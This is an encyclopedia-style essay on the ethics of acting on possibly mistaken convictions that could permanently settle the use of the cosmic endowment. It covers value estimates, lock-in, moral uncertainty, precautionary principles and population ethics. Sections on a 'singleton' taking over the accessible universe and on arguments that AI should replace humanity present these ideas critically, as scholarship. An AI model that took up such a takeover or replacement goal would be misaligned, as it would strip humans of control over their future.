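# Acting on a mistaken conviction when the long-term future is at stake: the ethics of the error and the precautionary principles proposed for it

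## The cosmic endowment and the decisions that could settle its use

The cosmic endowment is all the matter, energy and time that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Philosophers became interested in it because of its size. If humanity survives and spreads, almost everyone who will ever live may live in the future and beyond Earth, under conditions that a few people set early on. A person, group or civilisation may one day be able to settle how the endowment is used, and may feel sure of the right use but be wrong. Philosophers disagree about how anyone in that position should decide. Some would have them follow their honest best estimate, some would forbid any gamble with the whole future, and others would have them wait, or act only once outsiders agree.

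### How large the endowment is

The space between distant galaxies is expanding at a growing rate, and nothing travels faster than light, so a ship that leaves today can reach only some galaxies, however long it travels. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls the region still within reach the affectable universe. It shrinks a little every year. Ord puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years, measured at today's distances, which takes in less than 5% of the galaxies now observable from Earth. The best-known estimate of the endowment uses a slightly smaller radius of 4,740 megaparsecs, or about 15.5 billion light years, which Gott, Jurić and colleagues calculated from earlier satellite data in *A Map of the Universe*. Both results assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, though Ord warns that this is not settled science.

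How many stars a civilisation could settle depends heavily on the speed of its probes. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose figures most later writers use, estimates a few times 10^18 stars for probes travelling at half the speed of light and somewhat more than 10^20 at 99% of it. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives a figure of 4 × 10^20.

Estimating how many lives the stars could support takes more assumptions, and Bostrom has published two figures. He gave a figure of 10^52 human lives in a 2013 paper on existential risk, which Tarsney (2019) quotes in a discussion of decision theory in *Exceeding Expectations*, and 10^58 in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom offers both figures as lower bounds, and both include people who would exist as computer programs.

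The larger figure assumes that a civilisation surrounds each star with solar collectors, uses the power to run computers close to the physical limit of energy efficiency, and keeps them running for as long as the star shines. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, this would allow at least 10^85 computational operations in total, or about 10^65 for each of 10^20 stars. The figure also assumes that a program, called an emulation, can reproduce the workings of a human brain in enough detail to have that person's experiences, and that a century of such experience takes about 10^27 operations. Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives.

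Biological people need far more room than simulated ones. If one star in ten has a habitable planet, and each of those planets supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, with each person living for a century, then the average star yields 10^15 lives and the whole endowment about 10^35. Arbital uses still rougher numbers for simulated people. It assumes 10^42 operations a second from each star and 10^16 a second for each person, which would let 10^26 people live around one star at the same time. The same entry doubts that 10^16 operations a second would be enough for a computer to reproduce a brain faithfully.

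Bostrom's two bounds differ by a factor of a million, and his digital and biological counts by a factor of 10^23. These estimates depend on guesses about engineering, a view about what counts as a life, and the assumption that no other civilisation has already claimed the territory, so they should not be read as measurements. But even the lowest estimate is about 10^24 times the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived, and most arguments about the endowment require only that it be vastly larger than anything at stake in ordinary life.

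### Decisions that could settle its use

Almost nothing anyone does today has a foreseeable effect on distant galaxies. The most important exceptions are decisions that risk extinction, build particular values into a dominant AI system or a world government, or set the terms on which people settle space.

Extinction is the simplest way the use of the endowment could be settled. If humanity dies out before it or its successors leave the solar system, no one from Earth will use the endowment. Extinction is also the clearest case of an existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. A civilisation can survive such a catastrophe, for instance under a regime that wastes what it controls and that no one can remove.

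The worry about a dominant AI system or a world government is lock-in, which means fixing values, institutions or uses of resources so that no one can change them any more. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for an agent that is internally coordinated and has no opponents. In the chapter that *Superintelligence 8* summarises, he argues that a singleton with only human intelligence could take over much of the accessible universe, provided that it was patient and careful about existential risks. If he is right, the values of the first singleton could decide the use of everything within reach, and whoever chose those values would have made the choice for everyone who came later.

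The terms of space settlement could have the same effect even without a ruler. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, builds on an earlier model in which a civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. A single early project could therefore determine who owns what, and what the probes build when they arrive. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that competition could push settlers to use more and more of what they find for further settlement, which he calls burning the cosmic commons.

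Distance makes such terms hard to revise. Ord points out that once a ship has travelled more than half the radius of the affectable universe, neither it nor any signal it sends can ever get back. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so seven eighths of the affectable universe lies beyond that halfway mark. People at home could send the settlers new instructions for a while, but they would never find out how the settlers responded. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) likens settling this outer region, as seen from the home galaxy, to settling the inside of a black hole.

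Researchers disagree about how much weight the non-extinction cases deserve. Bostrom has proposed that people who care equally about all times should make reducing existential risk their only priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues instead that many interventions can substantially change the long-term future in other ways, and that focusing only on existential risk can even lead to harmful decisions.

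### Three kinds of mistaken conviction

A conviction here means a belief that someone holds firmly enough to act on. Convictions about the endowment can be mistaken about facts, morality or philosophy, and the kind of error matters because some kinds are much more likely to be caught in time than others.

The conviction that something is safe is a factual one, so evidence bears on it directly. Staff at a laboratory, for example, might be certain that a virus they have altered cannot spread between people. They can run tests, study past accidents and ask other laboratories to repeat the work, but the most decisive evidence may be an outbreak.

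There is no comparable test for the moral conviction that pleasure is all that matters. A world government that held it might turn the output of every star into the simplest experience that feels good. If friendship, knowledge or freedom matter as well, the government would have thrown away most of the value of the future. Its instruments would still show success, because they measure pleasure and there would be a great deal of it.

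A civilisation with the philosophical conviction that emulations of people are conscious might replace its biological members with them, because emulations need much less energy. If the emulations feel nothing, the civilisation would end up with an enormous amount of computation that benefits no one. Behaviour would not reveal the mistake, since a faithful copy of a person would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any. Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives assumes that emulations are conscious, and counting only biological lives reduces it to roughly 10^35.

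A real plan for the endowment would probably assume that the technology works, that the goal is worth having, and that the beings it is meant to help can benefit. It could fail if any one of these assumptions were false.

### Credence, expected value and moral uncertainty

People hold most beliefs with some doubt. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, so someone with a credence of 0.9 in a theory thinks it has a one in ten chance of being false. People often act on a credence of 0.9 as if they were certain, and they are usually right to, because they can correct errors as they turn up.

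Expected value is the usual way of turning credences into decisions. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue plan with an even chance of saving 100 people or no one has an expected value of 50 lives, so it ranks above a plan that is certain to save 40. Tarsney describes ranking options this way as the standard view in normative decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose when they do not know what will happen.

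The method can be applied to the endowment by taking Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives and assuming only a 1% chance that it is correct. A project that lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would then save 10^30 lives in expectation. (Bostrom himself gives the value as a hundred billion times that of a billion lives, which is 10^20, so he understates his case by a factor of ten billion.) One of the main disputes in the field is whether anyone should act on a calculation of this kind. Tarsney thinks that choosing the long shot is rationally permissible but not required.

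People can also have credences in moral views. Someone may know how many hens a farm keeps and how the hens are faring, and still be unsure how much a hen's suffering matters. Uncertainty about which moral view is right, as distinct from uncertainty about facts, is called moral uncertainty. A person might have a credence of 0.7 in the view that only pleasure and pain matter and 0.3 in a view on which knowledge or fairness also matters. Computing an expected value from these credences requires a common scale for comparing a loss under one view with a gain under the other, and philosophers dispute whether such a scale exists.

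### What a precautionary principle contains

Calculating an expected value also requires probabilities, and often no reliable ones are available. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reserves "risk" for cases where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. In cases of "uncertainty" the outcomes are known but meaningful probabilities are not, and in cases of "ignorance" even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Precautionary principles are one proposal for how to choose without reliable probabilities. In the broad sense used here, a precautionary principle is any rule that requires protective action against a grave possible harm before anyone has proved the harm.

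The precautionary principle has dozens of versions. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that they share one structure, which Turner and Hartzell set out and build on in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). Each version has a damage condition, which specifies the harm an activity might do, a knowledge condition, which specifies how much anyone must know about the causal link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy, such as a ban, regulation or research on alternatives. When an activity meets both conditions, the remedy applies.

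Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development, is the standard example of a precautionary principle. Its opening sentence commits states to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it sets a low bar for knowledge, since "lack of full scientific certainty" may not serve "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

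This is weaker than it sounds because, as Turner and Hartzell observe, a government that takes no precautions still complies so long as it does not give scientific uncertainty as its excuse. A stronger version comes from the 1998 Wingspread Conference, a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists. Their statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, and it places the burden of proof on those who propose the activity.

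Manson's structure can apply beyond pollution and public health, including to the cosmic endowment. In such a rule, the damage could be the permanent loss of most of the endowment's value, the required knowledge could be a credence above 1% that a plan would cause that loss, and the remedy could be delay.

### The council example

To compare the rival views, imagine a simplified case in which a council can fix the use of the whole endowment now. The council has a credence of 0.9 in its theory of the best use, which includes what kinds of minds should exist and how they should live. Once it acts, no one can undo the result. The future is worth 1 if the theory is right and 0 if it is wrong, perhaps because the minds that fill the galaxies feel nothing. In a harsher version, a wrong theory makes the future worth −1, as it might if those minds suffered.

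The council can also wait and study further, which would raise its chance of being right to 99%, but each year of waiting carries a 0.1% chance of extinction. Extinction counts as 0 in both versions.

| | Act now | Wait, then act |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the theory acted on is right | 90% | 99%, if humanity survives the wait |
| Chance of extinction before acting | none | 0.1% for each year of waiting |
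| Value if the theory is right | 1 | 1 |
| Value if the theory is wrong | 0 (harsher version: −1) | 0 (harsher version: −1) |
| Value if humanity goes extinct | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative. No one knows the yearly risk of extinction to within a factor of ten, and no one has a method for showing that a moral theory is 90% likely to be true. The example also makes the council's decision easier than a real one might be. It gives the council probabilities it can trust, which makes the case one of risk in the encyclopedia's sense, and it assumes that study brings the council closer to the truth. It also treats every future as a complete success or a complete failure, whereas *Beyond Existential Risk* allows for a great many in between. The example deliberately leaves out how many years the council would have to wait to reach 99%.

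## Why a mistake about the endowment would be graver than other mistakes

Surgeons and investors often act on a credence of 0.9, and few people would call them reckless. The council in the example has the same chance of being wrong, but its decision differs in the scale and permanence of the possible loss, the lack of any earlier attempt to learn from, and the fact that nearly everyone affected has no say. People who worry about such decisions tend to treat these differences as a single reason for concern, but they support different conclusions, and some are weaker reasons than they look.

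### Scale

Even on the biological count of about 10^35 lives, a plan that wasted 1% of the endowment would mean 10^33 fewer lives, which is 10^22 times the number of people who have ever lived. A plan can also waste the endowment by using too little of it. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) of the research organisation Forethought count 20 billion galaxies within reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

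Scale alone is not a reason for either caution or haste. It multiplies what the council gains if it is right and what it loses if it is wrong by the same factor, so the odds needed to justify acting don't change. But it does make improving the odds worth a great deal of effort, since each extra percentage point in the chance of being right is worth another 10^33 lives.

All this assumes that it is bad if future people never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so a future that never comes harms nobody. The usual reply is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Large policies change who meets whom and when, and so change which people are born. A government that heats the planet for profit could then tell the people who later suffer that it did them no harm, because they would not otherwise have existed. Most people find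 that defence unacceptable. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* describes the view that we owe little to future generations as extreme, with few adherents. On a more moderate view, we must not leave future people badly off but need not create them. Someone who holds this view could be indifferent to galaxies staying empty but still object strongly to filling them with miserable lives.

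### Permanence

Most mistakes stop doing harm once someone corrects them. Suppose the council fills the endowment with the wrong kind of life and its successors correct this after a thousand years. If the endowment lasts a billion years, the mistake wastes about a millionth of its value, whereas a mistake that nobody could ever correct would waste all of it. This kind of error is therefore grave more because it is permanent than because it is large.

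In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the matter. Congress hoped to stop the southern states from seceding, but too few states ratified it. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong. Congress also wrote Prohibition into the Constitution, but left the amendment process alone, so the country could repeal it after thirteen years.

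A mistake can also become permanent by removing everyone who would want to undo it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, points out that human values exist physically only in human brains. If something destroys them there, he writes, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". In past cases of moral progress, there was always someone left to object. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020), a blog post, observes that slavery, torture as punishment and the denial of political equality are all far less common than they were. People could end such practices because their ancestors had not managed to make them permanent.

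### A single attempt, made for others

A mistake about the endowment would be permanent, and the council has no earlier endowments to learn from. An amputation is also permanent, but a surgeon can learn from thousands of earlier ones. Nor can the council rely on averages, as an insurer with a million policies can, because its plan has an expected value of 0.9 but the future will be worth either 1 or 0.

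The council might settle one galaxy as a trial before it settled the rest. The trial might reveal practical mistakes, such as habitats that fail or settlers who go to war. Williams says that later legislators, having lived under Prohibition, were bound to know more about its effects, and he recommends sunset clauses, which end a law unless people with experience of it choose to keep it. The lack of trial and error therefore makes factual mistakes graver, but it adds less to the gravity of moral and philosophical mistakes, which people could repeat many times without noticing.

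The council would also be deciding for others. Even if all eight billion people now alive voted for its plan, they would make up less than one in 10^25 of those affected. Staking one's own savings on a strong hunch may be foolish, but a trustee who stakes a child's inheritance that way wrongs the child. Still, every generation makes decisions for people not yet born, whom no procedure could consult, and most of the people in the council's future would exist only because of its choice.

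People born under the council's plan could not repeal it the way they could repeal an ordinary law, so the council would take away every later vote as well as the first. They could complain of this even if the theory were right. If it were wrong, they would be living with a mistake they neither made nor could correct, which is plausibly worse than suffering from a mistake of their own.

### Whether one moral error could lose most of the value

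A real theory, unlike the council's, might be right about most things, but Yudkowsky thinks that would not be enough. He holds that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them.

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feelings that people most enjoy without caring what they are about, and spend eternity feeling that it had made discoveries and found love when it had done neither. A third might make real discoveries but have no consciousness to enjoy them, though he admits he does not know whether such a mind is possible. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, compares the problem to dialling nine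 of the ten digits in a phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

Yudkowsky leaves most of the supporting argument to his earlier posts, so the essay relies largely on these illustrations. They are persuasive about a single mind that pursues its aims with enormous power, but less so about a civilisation whose people want different things, because a value that one group lacks might survive in another.

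Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why moral disagreements that hardly matter now could matter much more later. Some philosophers think that well-being consists only of good experiences, some that it consists of getting what one wants, and others that it also includes goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today all of them can recommend money, health and education, because these usually help on every account. A civilisation that could design its own inhabitants would have to choose, for example, between minds in constant bliss and minds that strive, learn and make friends. If it chose by the wrong account, it could lose most of the value it might have had.

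Their model treats the value of the future as a product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1. Suppose the factors are the number of beings and how conscious, happy, free and varied they are. If four of the scores are perfect and one is 0.1, the average score is 0.82, but the product is only 0.1. If all five scores are 0.82, the average is the same, but the product is 0.37. One large shortfall therefore does more damage than the same total shortfall spread evenly across all five factors.

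Moorhouse and MacAskill then draw every score at random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the average future is worth 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others, which they treat here as the best feasible future, is worth about 0.48. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, or roughly 7% as much as the best. By the same arithmetic, only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much as the best.

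The model multiplies the scores, which is plausible for consciousness, because happiness that nobody feels is worth nothing. Multiplying is more doubtful for variety. A galaxy of free and happy people who are all alike would be missing something, but many would say that it kept far more than a tenth of its value. The model also treats the scores as unrelated, but people careful enough to get one question right are probably more likely to get the next one right, which would make high products more common. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how things would go if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best future, and they allow that such an effort might hit even a narrow target.

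A future can fall far short of its potential without being bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that our world, even without its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. Yudkowsky expects an almost worthless universe if things go wrong, while Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about a pleasant one that could have been vastly better.

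Critics can resist the whole argument by holding that value is bounded, so that beyond some point more good things add little. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people with very little suffering. If that already comes close to the upper limit, the council could get many things wrong and still do well. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that few bounded views allow so much room for error. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may be infinite and contain many other civilisations, humanity's share is so small that value still grows almost in proportion to the resources humanity uses.

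The limit would have to apply to humanity's own contribution, and much would then depend on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose good lives can add at most 1 to the total and terrible lives can subtract at most 1, and one star system of either kind gets halfway to its limit. A civilisation that fills 10^20 star systems with good lives and one with terrible lives then scores at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

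A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is more forgiving, but it has a strange consequence. A million galaxies of good lives and a million of bad ones would cancel out, and adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one. These are real costs, though a person who cannot believe that a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia may prefer to accept them. (Whether a limit on value makes a good rule for decisions is a further question.)

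### Many poor lives or fewer good ones

In population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, one number in a moral theory can decide whether a future is excellent or terrible. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare, so a person with welfare w adds w. On a critical-level view, that person adds w − c, where c is some positive level of welfare, so a life below that level counts against the total.

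On a welfare scale, 0 is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, and 100 is the best possible life. The council can use the endowment to support either 10^35 lives that are slightly worth living or 10^33 very good lives, with a hundred times the resources per person.

| | Large population | Small population |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 10^35 | 10^33 |
| Welfare of each life | 2 | 80 |
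| Value on the total view | 2 × 10^35 | 8 × 10^34 |
| Value on a critical-level view with c = 5 | −3 × 10^35 | 7.5 × 10^34 |

On the total view, the large population is two and a half times as good as the small one. For the same lives, a critical level of 5 makes the large population much worse than an empty universe, and four times as bad as the small population is good. With a critical level of 1, the large population would still rank higher, as it does on the total view. The ranking reverses at a critical level of about 1.2.

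Both views are hard to dismiss, but each has uncomfortable implications. The total view implies that enough lives barely worth living are better than any number of wonderful ones. A critical level of 5 implies that adding one person in agony, at −100, is less bad than adding a hundred people who are mildly glad to be alive, at 2 each, since the first lowers total value by 105 and the second by 300. A council with a credence of 0.9 in the total view might well choose the large population, with up to a 10% chance of creating something worse than nothing.

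### How likely a serious moral error is

Such cases would matter less if serious moral errors were rare. Williams argues that nearly every society has been party to a moral catastrophe, meaning serious, large-scale and widely shared wrongdoing. The Romans called themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had given up human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Williams, who says he is not a historian, has the impression that many conquerors, inquisitors and slave owners sincerely thought they were in the right. He argues that our society is probably party to a catastrophe too, since it would be surprising if ours were the first generation without such blind spots.

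The moral record has also improved. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* argues that if people are still getting better, they have probably not finished, and their descendants will find fault with things they now accept.

Williams's second argument does not depend on history. A society can go wrong about who matters, what harms them, how to punish, whom to help and much else. If it is 95% confident on each of 15 independent questions, its confidence that it has made no catastrophic mistake should be 0.95^15, or about 46%. To have a credence of 0.9 in a theory with 15 independent parts, the council would need to be about 99.3% sure of each part.

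The questions may not be independent. If the same good judgement settled all of them, so that the answers were either all right or all wrong, the overall figure would stay at 95%. Williams thinks the true figure is lower than 46%, since a fuller list would be longer and many of the possible mistakes are opposites. A society may punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, for example, and avoiding one mistake brings it closer to the other. He also assumes that there are moral facts to be wrong about. Someone who denies this can reject the argument, but will then find it hard to say in what sense the council's moral theory could be mistaken.

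### The conviction that AI should replace humanity

Some people already believe that AI systems should take humanity's place, and the result would be permanent if they fully acted on that belief. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond human beings that we would want it to replace us. In October 2026 Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence "to the stars" a great success for "a biological bootloader", meaning a species that exists to start up its successor. The philosopher Émile Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk to be endorsing replacement.

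Shiller defends the idea carefully. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally important trait of human minds, including consciousness, but without the cruelty, ageing and impossible desires that evolution gave us. Most people agree that it would be wrong to benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gained, even if our choice changed who was born. Shiller finds no good way to accept this while denying that we have a reason to make future generations much better off when we would lose little. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if artificial minds had them. He concludes that the decent thing would be to let humanity dwindle over several generations and leave the resources to its successors. He rules out force and suicide, and he does not claim that anyone would be obliged to go along with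 it.

He also answers two objections. The first is that people might improve themselves instead. He expects that designing a good life from scratch would be easier than repairing a human one, and argues that human bodies would still use more resources. The second is that humanity adds valuable diversity to the world. He replies that artificial minds could differ from one another much more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

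The argument is weakest where Shiller assumes that the successors would be conscious, which he does because he cannot properly defend the claim in the paper. He calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had succeeded in making them conscious. If they felt nothing, most of the value might be lost. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a related proposal, allows that knowledge or achievement might have some value without experience, but doubts that it would have much. It suggests that few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they gained encyclopaedic knowledge.

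Nobody would be well placed to correct the error. The successors would control the resources and might insist that they were happy, and any remaining human communities would have little power to intervene. Many people alive today might never have had a say in the decision. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recalls an employee of a large AI laboratory who spoke of humanity's permanent loss of power as though someone else had already decided it. Defenders of replacement can answer that the opposite conviction is equally dangerous. If Shiller is right, a government that reserved the endowment for humans forever would shut out far better lives, and that loss would be permanent too.

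### Losing value and creating suffering

A universe of unconscious machines would be a terrible waste, but nobody in it would suffer. Other mistakes could lead to futures worse than empty space. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the product model for leaving such futures out, since multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative value. These futures could arise without malice. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one society that treats conscious programs as ordinary software, to be used as their owners wish, and another that tolerates some suffering out of respect for people's autonomy.

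Suppose that acting on the council's theory makes the future worth 1 if the theory is right and −k if it is wrong, where k measures how bad the resulting suffering is compared with the good that a right theory would bring. For a council that is 90% sure, acting now has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1k. This is 0.9 if a mistake only wastes the endowment, and 0.8 in the harsher version of the example, where k is 1. Once k exceeds 9, the expected value is negative, and the council would do worse by acting than by letting humanity die out. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a view on which the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good. If k is 10,000, the expected value of acting is about −999.

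There are reasons to give suffering extra weight. Even someone who sees no harm in an empty universe can object to a miserable one, because people who suffer can complain, while people who never exist cannot. Many people also think it worse to inflict harm than to withhold a benefit. Shiller warns against taking this too far, because almost any policy that affects the distant future will do both good and harm. If no benefit could ever make up for a harm, nearly all such policies would be wrong. His argument rules out an absolute ban on causing suffering, but it is compatible with counting suffering more heavily than lost happiness.

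A council could not make its use of the endowment safe just by giving suffering more weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on some views that focus on suffering, the only good outcome might be to leave most of the reachable universe untouched as a nature preserve. On the total view, a council that did so would lose almost all the value the endowment could have produced.

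## Whether sincere conviction excuses the person who acts on it

A council that wasted its endowment in good faith would do as much damage as one that wasted it out of greed, but most people would judge the sincere council's members less harshly. In his notes on *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, the philosopher Gideon Rosen (1999) separates the claim that an act was wrong from the claim that the person who did it is to blame. Both claims are also separate from how bad the outcome was.

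In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), Elizabeth Harman gives the example of Anne, who hands her dying husband what she has every reason to think is the cure, but is in fact poison. Objectively, she should not have given it to him. Subjectively, given what she believed, she did what she should, and she is not to blame unless she was careless in forming the belief. A person can also be to blame without causing harm. As Alexander Guerrero points out in *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), someone who demolishes a building without checking inside can be to blame even if it was empty.

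Blame would not restore the endowment, but a council that wants to act responsibly still has to know beforehand how much care is enough and whether its remaining doubts should stop it from acting.

### The Catholic dispute over doubtful opinions

Catholic theologians argued about this in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. A merchant might ask his confessor whether a certain loan counted as usury, which was a sin, and learn that the authorities disagreed. He would then want to know whether he could act on the lenient opinion. Theologians called an opinion "probable" if good reasons or respected authorities supported it, so an opinion and its opposite could both be probable.

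Tutiorists, whose name comes from the Latin for "safer", told the merchant to refuse the loan even if the lenient opinion was more likely to be true. Probabiliorists let him make the loan if the lenient opinion was more likely. Probabilists let him make it as long as the lenient opinion had good support, even if the strict opinion had more. The Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina stated the probabilist view in 1577, and many Jesuits adopted it. They argued that a doubtful law does not bind, so people keep their freedom until someone shows that the law applies.

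Blaise Pascal ridiculed probabilism in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57). His fictional Jesuit explains that a single learned doctor can make an opinion probable. Learned doctors disagreed about a great deal, so people could usually find one who permitted what they wanted to do. Pascal was writing satire, and careful probabilists asked for serious reasons as well as a doctor's authority. Pope Innocent XI condemned a list of lax opinions in 1679, and in 1690 Alexander VIII condemned the opposite extreme, the strict tutiorist claim that one may not follow even the most probable opinion.

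Tutiorism is an early precautionary principle for moral belief. In Manson's terms, the damage is sin, the knowledge condition is a real doubt about whether the act is sinful, and the remedy is not to do it.

A probabiliorist council with a credence of 0.9 in its theory could act at once. A probabilist council could act on a credence of 0.4 if reputable thinkers defended the theory. That would permit a great deal, since capable philosophers have defended even replacing humanity with machines. A tutiorist council would wait, but it would still have doubts at a credence of 0.99, and a strict one could never act. Waiting isn't clearly innocent either, since each year of it risks extinction. Unlike the merchant, who could always refuse the loan, the council may have no option that every serious moral view permits.

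### Moral risk and the rule against killing in doubt

Dan Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, defends a view related to tutiorism but milder. He argues that someone who has studied and rejected every argument against abortion has not finished deliberating, because her objections may rest on theories of personal identity, or on thought experiments about being kidnapped to keep a violinist alive, that clever people often get wrong. He compares someone who stops there to a husband who bets the farm on a complicated forecast of currencies and demand, and dismisses the chance of error because he has answered every objection he knows.

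A person who knows all the facts can still make a moral mistake. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", was already religious when he captained a slave ship, and he knew what happened on board. He later turned against the trade and explained that "custom, example, and interest had blinded my eyes".

Moller concludes that the risk of serious wrongdoing is a reason against an act, but that other reasons can outweigh it. In one of his examples, which Brian Weatherson (2014) quotes in *Running Risks Morally*, a medical school dean must choose between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee accept plan B, but four of them think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Plan A's only advantage is slightly less paperwork, and it seems very wrong for the dean to choose it. The council also has a reason to wait, but waiting has greater disadvantages than extra paperwork, and the losses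 from a few centuries of delay could outweigh the doubt.

Guerrero proposes a firmer rule for killing, "Don't Know, Don't Kill". Under this rule, a person who knows that she does not know whether an organism has significant moral status is blameworthy for killing it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to. In his example, Douglas has thought hard about whether pigs have the kind of moral status that would make it wrong to kill one for food, and he still does not know. He has other food he would enjoy, but he kills a pig because he likes the taste of pork. Guerrero accepts that Douglas is not to blame for his ignorance, but thinks he is to blame for killing the pig.

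The principle would apply to a council that planned to clear simple animals from the planets it settled, but it might not stop the council. Guerrero mentions, without adopting it, a more precise version for people whose credence in the animal's moral status lies between 0.35 and 0.65. A council that is 90% sure the animals do not matter has a credence of 0.1, so this version would not cover it. The principle also makes an exception for people who believe that something very important compels them to act, and a council convinced of its theory would believe this. Most of the council's possible mistakes concern whom to create, so it would also need a parallel rule against creating minds that might suffer.

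### The case that moral doubt is irrelevant

Someone who maximises expected value across moral views may have to avoid an act that has only a small chance of being gravely wrong. On this basis, the Uehiro Centre's *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* calls killing animals for food "morally reckless". Harman and Weatherson deny that moral recklessness of this kind is a wrong.

Harman compares two people who are as sure as the council is. Barbara has promised to practise at a shooting range, and is 90% sure that nobody is behind the targets. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he should, but he has been listening to a speaker who says that teaching women to drive is gravely wrong, and he thinks there is a 10% chance that the speaker is right. Barbara should not shoot, but Harman thinks that Bob should teach his daughter,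 and that she could fairly resent him if he refused out of caution. The difference is that Barbara is unsure whether shooting would hurt someone, while Bob knows what his act would do and is unsure only whether it is wrong.

On this view, whether the council's 10% doubt matters depends on what it is about. If the council is unsure whether emulations feel anything, it is in Barbara's position and should be cautious. If it is unsure whether pleasure is all that matters, its doubt is irrelevant, and what it should do depends on whether pleasure really is all that matters.

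Harman concludes that what people ought to do does not depend on their moral credences. Her main argument is that if it did, someone who acted on a false moral view he was certain of would be doing what he subjectively ought to do, and so would be blameless. In her example, Max works for a Mafia family and is certain that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's money. Harman thinks he is plainly to blame, because he knows he is killing innocent people.

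In reply, Andrew Sepielli argues in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting* (2017) that a theory of moral uncertainty can avoid such results. It can describe a person's best attempt to do what she has objective reason to do. One way to develop this is to consider what Max's evidence supports rather than what he believes. Nothing he knew made it certain, or even likely, that he should kill for money.

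Weatherson objects to the motive behind moral caution. In his example, Martha has studied the ethics of eating meat and is nearly sure that it is permissible. If she orders tofu just in case, her motive is to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be. She is not acting for the cow's sake, since she has concluded that its interests do not count for enough. Weatherson, following Michael Smith, regards this motive as a fetish, because good people care about their friends, honesty and fairness rather than about rightness in the abstract. He compares Martha to Bruce, who is nearly sure that only health, happiness and friendship make a life go well. He argues that it would be perverse for Bruce to give up an evening of video games with friends for an art gallery he would enjoy less, just in case art matters too.

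Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies that moral caution requires this motive, that the motive is bad, and that the quality of a person's motives determines what she ought to do. The council example supports him on the first point. A member who thinks that friendship might matter could hesitate out of concern for people who would have to live without it, without thinking about rightness at all. Weatherson himself accepts that people may avoid the risk of being cowardly or of free-riding. A council could likewise refuse to risk being a tyrant to everyone born later.

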